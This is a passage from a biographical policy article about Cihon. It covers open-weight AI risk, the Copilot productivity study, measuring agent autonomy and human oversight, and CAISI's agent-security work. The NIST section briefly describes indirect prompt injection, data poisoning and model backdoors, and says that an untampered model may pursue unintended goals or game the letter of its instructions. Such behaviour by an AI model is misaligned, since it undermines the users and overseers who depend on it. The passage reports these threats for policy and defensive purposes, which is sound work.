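Kapoor and colleagues then applied the test to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They stressed that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk to society. They also acknowledged that the test does not weigh risks against benefits, so it can't settle whether to release a model, and that it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. The low rating for vulnerability detection depends on the balance between attackers and defenders not changing dramatically as models improve. Anyone applying the test to today's much more capable models would have to check whether that still holds.

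### Do open weights add risk?

A month later GitHub used the idea in its lobbying. President Biden had ordered a report on powerful open-weight models, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for comments. In a filing dated 27 March 2024 and signed by Linksvayer and Cihon, GitHub cited the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, which Cihon had co-written, to argue that officials should compare open models with other available AI rather than with a world without AI.

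The first argument for restrictions is that a company loses control of a model when it publishes the weights. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor how people use its model, block abusers and fix a flaw for everyone at once. A company that publishes them can't do any of this reliably, and it can't take them back. Users can train the safeguards out of the model and share the altered copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that developers should therefore set more cautious triggers for open-weight models when they test them before release. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, so it is hard to attribute the conclusion to hostility towards such models.

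This case is much stronger because no later rule can recall weights that people have already copied. The marginal risk test requires evidence before anyone concludes that open models are more dangerous, which is sensible when a government can reverse a mistake. But NTIA acknowledged in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that evidence for restrictions might appear only after somebody had developed or released a dangerous model.

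GitHub conceded that open models add some risk of malicious use, but argued that safeguards on closed models also fail, for example at stopping misinformation and malicious code, and that states can build powerful models themselves. Against misuse by individuals and smaller groups, GitHub relied on what it called societal resilience. When many people look for flaws in software, its maintainers learn of the flaws and issue patches, which makes it harder for a state to hoard them. GitHub expected a wide spread of AI models to strengthen defences in a similar way. It also argued that restrictions in one country would not stop releases in another, and that few people had the skills to retrain a model for harm. It therefore wanted governments to regulate complete AI systems and their uses, and prepare for criminal misuse, before restricting models.

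The resilience argument is strongest where defenders can patch a flaw quickly. It's less convincing for sexual images of real people, where Cihon's paper with Kapoor and colleagues found considerable added risk and no easy defence. The reply about states is also incomplete. GitHub accepted that open models may help groups that can't build their own, and Tse and colleagues think the risk from the largest models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, who can afford to run and modify them. A criminal group could afford that and still be far from able to train such a model.

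GitHub's claim about accidents is also open to challenge. It argued that open weights pose no marginal risk from "reckless use", such as deploying a biased or unsuitable system, and that better documentation may even make open models safer. But fine-tuning, which means training a model further for a particular task, can unintentionally weaken its safeguards, as Tse and colleagues point out, and fixes reach open-weight models only if downstream developers install them. Fine-tuning can also weaken closed models where providers allow it, so open and closed models differ less in this respect than they first appear to. The problem of uninstalled fixes is specific to copies that the developer no longer controls.

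NTIA received 332 comments and published its report in July 2024. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, measure how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. GitHub had also argued that the evidence did not support restrictions at the time. NTIA put more emphasis than GitHub on preparing for restrictions and was open to compulsory audits and disclosures where appropriate.

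### Who is responsible once a model is out

If a developer loses control of a model on release, others have to do some of the work of preventing harm. GitHub and the Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit that brings companies, academics and campaigners together, held a workshop on this on 11 April 2024. That July, PAI published the resulting report, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), which gives special thanks to Cihon, Linksvayer and three others. In his post about it, Cihon wrote that policymakers often understood closed services better than open collaborations, and GitHub hoped the report would help them see who does what.

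The report maps the "value chain", meaning everyone from the suppliers of chips and data to the final users. Srikumar and colleagues use the example of sexual images made without consent. The original developer can screen its training data, and anyone who adapts the model can add filters. A hosting site can remove model versions made to produce such images, an app developer can add detection and a way to report abuse, and a social network can limit the spread of the images. None of these steps is enough on its own for an open model, and it can easily happen that no one takes responsibility.

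The authors list 15 measures, of which ten aim to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond to it. They also acknowledge the measures' weaknesses. Users can run an open model without its watermarking software. A licence that bans harmful uses is hard to enforce, and usually only the rights holder or its agent can try. A hosting site could review models before upload, but this would slow down developers who post frequent revisions and might make the site a publisher instead of a neutral platform.

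GitHub appears on the map as a hosting site, so it had a stake in that last question. It told NTIA in its filing that it allows material with both harmful and legitimate uses, for research and education, but not models modified for malicious ends. Unlike some other hosts, it does not let people run models directly on the site.

The workshop ended without agreement on when a model becomes too dangerous to release openly. GitHub had asked the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI, where Cihon works) to help clarify what level of performance might count against release. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that thresholds specific to open-weight models still did not exist, and proposed a method for setting a margin of safety.

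### The Copilot experiment

Cihon also studied GitHub Copilot, a GitHub product that suggests code as a programmer works, from single lines to whole functions. At the time, it ran on OpenAI's Codex model. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), which Cihon wrote with Sida Peng, Eirini Kalliamvakou and Mert Demirer, tested whether Copilot made programmers faster. Peng worked at Microsoft Research, Kalliamvakou and Cihon at GitHub, and Demirer at MIT, so three of the four worked for Copilot's maker or its parent company. The team believed their study was the first controlled experiment on AI tools and productivity in professional software development.

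They recruited 95 programmers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and ran the experiment in May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release. They randomly assigned 45 people to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Everyone had to write a simple HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages, in JavaScript. The server did not need a real network connection. Both groups could search the internet, and participants earned between $20 and $160 depending on how quickly their program passed all 12 automatic tests.

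The programmers who finished with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 minutes for those who finished without it. That is 55.8% less time, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%. Peng and colleagues call this a 55.8% increase in productivity when they discuss the wider economy, but taking 55.8% less time would mean about 126% more output per hour. Participants guessed that Copilot raised productivity by 35%.

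The study has other limits besides the authors' ties. Only 35 people in each group completed the task and survey. The timing compares only those who finished, so random assignment gives less protection against differences between the groups. The job advertisement named Copilot, so people in the control group knew which tool they had not been given. Peng and colleagues suggest that less experienced programmers benefit more, and their abstract describes this as a promising way to help people into software careers. However, the estimate narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). They acknowledge that results may differ for large collaborative projects and that they did not examine code quality.

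Later trials found smaller gains and, in one case, a slowdown. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports that developers in a company setting were about 21% faster with AI. The research organisation METR then had 16 experienced open source developers do 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that they took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. These developers already knew their code well and spent extra effort checking and correcting suggestions, whereas Cihon's participants were writing a small program from a template. METR tested tools from early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and much stronger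 systems have since replaced them.

Two overviews from 2026 reach different conclusions about this research. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* finds a consistent link between tools like Copilot and higher productivity, but it includes gains that programmers only perceived, and METR's participants misjudged theirs. *AI-driven Software Development* calls the evidence mixed and attributes much of the variation to the task, the codebase, the programmer's experience and the time spent on review. It recommends judging the tools by measures such as defects, maintainability and security, which the Copilot experiment did not measure.

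## Research on AI agents and the move to the US government

At GitHub, Cihon had argued that governments should regulate complete AI systems and their uses before they restrict models. AI agents are systems of this kind, and he published a paper on them in 2024 and another in 2025. His first documented work for the US government was also about agents.

### Human oversight under existing law

In *Chilling autonomy*, Cihon argued that governments can use existing laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and computer crime to steer developers towards agents that allow appropriate human oversight. He was the only author, and he presented the paper as a poster in Vienna on 27 July 2024, at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. The workshop's programme appears in Lee, Cooper and colleagues' *2nd Workshop on Generative AI and Law (GenLaw '24)*. The paper's title seems to play on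 the "chilling effect", in which fear of legal trouble discourages people from doing something the law doesn't directly forbid.

Liability could give a company a reason to make an agent ask a person before it spends money or deletes files, because the company may have to pay for the agent's mistakes. Cihon continued the project with AI: Futures and Responsibility, a collaboration between two research centres at the University of Cambridge. His undated profile there lists the project as his current work.

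Later writers have been less confident in existing law. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents challenge rules that treat AI systems as fixed products affecting the world only through their human users. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives two examples. Tort law, which covers compensation for harm, traditionally relies on a clear causal link between a person's intent and the damage, but an agent can do things that nobody programmed or expected. Consumer law assumes that a human reads the disclosures before buying, which may not happen when an agent does the shopping.

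These objections are strongest after an agent has caused harm and a court has to decide who was at fault. Cihon was more interested in how the law affects developers' choices beforehand. But a developer who expects courts to struggle to assign fault has less reason to worry about being sued, so his argument works better for laws that require oversight directly than for laws that only punish bad results.

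### Measuring autonomy from code

A law that requires oversight also needs a way to tell how much oversight an agent has. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to assess this by reading an agent's code without running it. Cihon, still listed at GitHub, and Merlin Stein of the University of Oxford contributed equally. Their co-authors were Gagan Bansal of Microsoft, Sam Manning of GovAI and Kevin Xu of GitHub. The authors discussed an earlier draft at a workshop in 2024 and released the paper in February 2025.

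Researchers usually assess an agent by giving it tasks and watching what it does, which costs money and can cause harm. Cihon and colleagues instead examined the orchestration code, the software that connects a language model to its tools and controls what happens next. They defined autonomy as the ability to carry out decisions without human oversight, and split it into impact (what the agent can do, and where) and oversight (how people can direct and monitor it).

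They tested the method on AutoGen, a popular open source framework for building agents. Bansal had co-written the 2023 paper on AutoGen, so the team knew the framework well but was not entirely independent of it. Three researchers scored ten applications that other developers had built with AutoGen. They looked for particular settings in the code, such as whether the application asks for human input always, only to end the task, or never. The table shows how many applications fell into each level and how well the raters agreed.

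| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only: 0 | Preset tools: 2 | Can run any code: 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing power: 1 | Docker container, which shields the host computer: 2 | Access to the internet and the host computer: 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence: 2 | Flexible but finite: 5 | No set end: 3 | 0.67 |
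| Human in the loop | Always consults the user: 2 | Consults the user about ending: 1 | Never consults the user: 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations: 5 | Logs: 5 | No logs: 0 | 0.47 |

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. The overall figure was 0.64, which the authors call substantial. Agreement was lowest on actions, at 0.30, and actions are arguably the attribute that matters most for risk. The raters disagreed there because developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks alongside AutoGen. But kappa also tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as eight of the ten did here, so the raters may have disagreed less than 0.30 suggests.

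The human-in-the-loop scores are also hard to interpret. Two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each had one sub-agent that consulted a person and others that did not. Under the scoring rules, this mixture should count as the middle level, but the paper's table puts Dream Team at the higher level and GraphRAG at the lower. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to compare an agent that asks for approval after each mouse click with one that asks only after trying several search tools.

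Their main policy suggestion concerns default settings. They found that most developers kept AutoGen's defaults, which would make the framework's creators a good focus for anyone who wants safer agents. Composio was an exception and consistently ran code outside Docker. However, AutoGen runs code in Docker by default, and seven of the ten applications scored at the higher level for environment, which indicates that someone has turned Docker off. Some of them are platforms that let users choose, which may partly explain these scores. Ten applications are too few to settle how much defaults matter.

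Reading code also can't reveal behaviour that appears only when an agent interacts with real users and websites. The authors presented the method as a complement to live tests and hoped to extend it to all open source AutoGen applications, with AI doing some of the grading.

### CAISI and Cihon's job there

The US AI Safety Institute began under President Biden, when leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with it voluntarily. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025.

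People disagree about how much the change meant. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed it as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a shift in emphasis from safety to standards and innovation, alongside a wider effort to loosen federal oversight. CAISI has kept testing models for dangerous capabilities, but its stated aims have become more commercial and national. In slides from March 2026, NIST listed the spread of AI through the US economy, foreign adoption of American AI and competition with China among the center's focus areas.

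TechCongress describes Cihon's job as leading industry partnerships and standards development. This closely matches the work of Partnerships, one of CAISI's six teams, as described in NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* (CAISI's later name). The team writes guidelines for companies and government agencies, manages agreements with AI labs and universities, and works with the rest of NIST on voluntary standards and with international standards bodies. NIST does not name the team's head. In 2019 Cihon had urged AI labs to take part in standards bodies, and the job gave him a chance to organise some of that work from inside government.

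Cihon probably joined CAISI between February 2025, when his paper on autonomy still listed GitHub as his affiliation, and 8 January 2026. How he was hired is unclear. TechCongress normally places people in Congress, and its biography of him does not mention a placement at CAISI. In December 2025 the center was seeking experts through ordinary federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits, according to Executive Gov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, and he could have come through any of these. TechCongress also lists him as an affiliate of the Johns Hopkins University School of Government and Policy, but does not explain what he does there.

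### The request for information on agent security

Cihon was the contact for NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, published in January 2026, though he may not have written it. NIST asked companies, security researchers and others to send evidence by 9 March.

The notice sets aside flaws that agents share with other software, such as faulty login systems, and concentrates on risks from the AI models inside them. It puts these into three classes:

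1. Attackers can manipulate a model through its data. They may corrupt the data it learns from, or hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent later reads, a method called indirect prompt injection.
2. Somebody may have deliberately built a backdoor into the model.
3. A model that nobody has tampered with may still threaten security, for instance because it satisfies the letter of its instructions in an unwanted way or pursues goals its developers did not intend.

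The third class is the most relevant to the dispute over CAISI's purpose because it treats unintended goals, a central worry in AI safety research, as a security problem that can arise without an attacker. The notice also mentions possible catastrophic harm, such as the use of agents to develop chemical or biological weapons. So the center had kept some of the old institute's concerns, though the notice also justifies the work by the need for wider adoption and American competitiveness.

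NIST wanted information about agents that can make lasting changes outside their own system. It excluded ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, and was interested in general AI security only where that directly affected agents.

Many of NIST's questions overlap with Cihon's 2025 paper. NIST asked how to restrict an agent's environment, when a person should approve an action, how to monitor agents after release, and what new risks arise when several agents work together. It also asked how to undo an agent's unwanted actions, which the paper had mostly left for later work. Another question, about whether open and closed models need different documentation, relates to his work at GitHub.

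Respondents had different priorities. The Future of Life Institute's *NIST RFI Response* draws on research into real incidents and ways to keep agents under human control. Two industry groups described how companies use agents in security work, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*.

CAISI summarised the responses in NIST AI 800-5, a report by Jared Riggs, Maia Hamin, Neil Perry, Benjamin Edelman and Cihon. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that basic cybersecurity practices still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to give practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

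This agreement is limited evidence of how serious the threats are, because the notice had already stated that agents face novel risks and that security problems could slow adoption. The respondents also chose to reply, and some of them build agents or sell security products. Their responses are more useful as a guide to what interested organisations want from NIST. The report's abstract does not give the number of responses.

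The report's date is also uncertain. NIST's citation record gives 18 May 2026, but its web page lists an update on 28 April, so the report may have come out in late April.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

While the request was still open, CAISI started a larger programme on agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, released on 17 February 2026, does not mention Cihon. AI agents fall within his job as TechCongress describes it, but whether he had any part in the initiative is undocumented.

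The initiative has three parts. First, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can develop into standards. It also tries to maintain American leadership in international standards bodies. Second, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), it works to remove obstacles to open protocols that let different agents and services communicate, while the National Science Foundation funds open source projects. Third, NIST researches how agents can prove their identity and how to test their security. The center also planned meetings, starting in April, on what prevents particular industries from adopting AI.

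In Cihon's 2019 terms, a common protocol is a network standard. Better security, however, would need an enforced standard, because some of the benefit goes to other people whose data or systems an agent might damage. NIST's guidelines are voluntary, so enforcement would have to come from customers, government contracts or new laws.

### The center since April 2026

CAISI soon had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and dismissed him within days, according to an Associated Press article on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce Department official described the appointment as temporary from the start, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Officials expected to name a permanent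 director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

The center's name changed again in September. Leong (2026) reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* that President Trump had ordered the government to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and NIST was using the new name by 30 September. None of the center's six teams was hiring at the time.

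The Associated Press reported on 8 November, citing two former officials who asked to remain anonymous, that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Formally, the center still reports to NIST's director. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

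The center had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on the safety of AI systems. The halt must have been recent, since NIST had posted news of the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. If the halt extends to guidelines, it would also affect the agent initiative, for which NIST had promised guidelines and research. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center, but said in a statement that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

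The last confirmation of Cihon's post is the report from April or May 2026, which came out before Fall resigned and before the center changed its name. TechCongress still lists him as a Senior Advisor, but its biography is undated and uses the center's old name, so it may be out of date.
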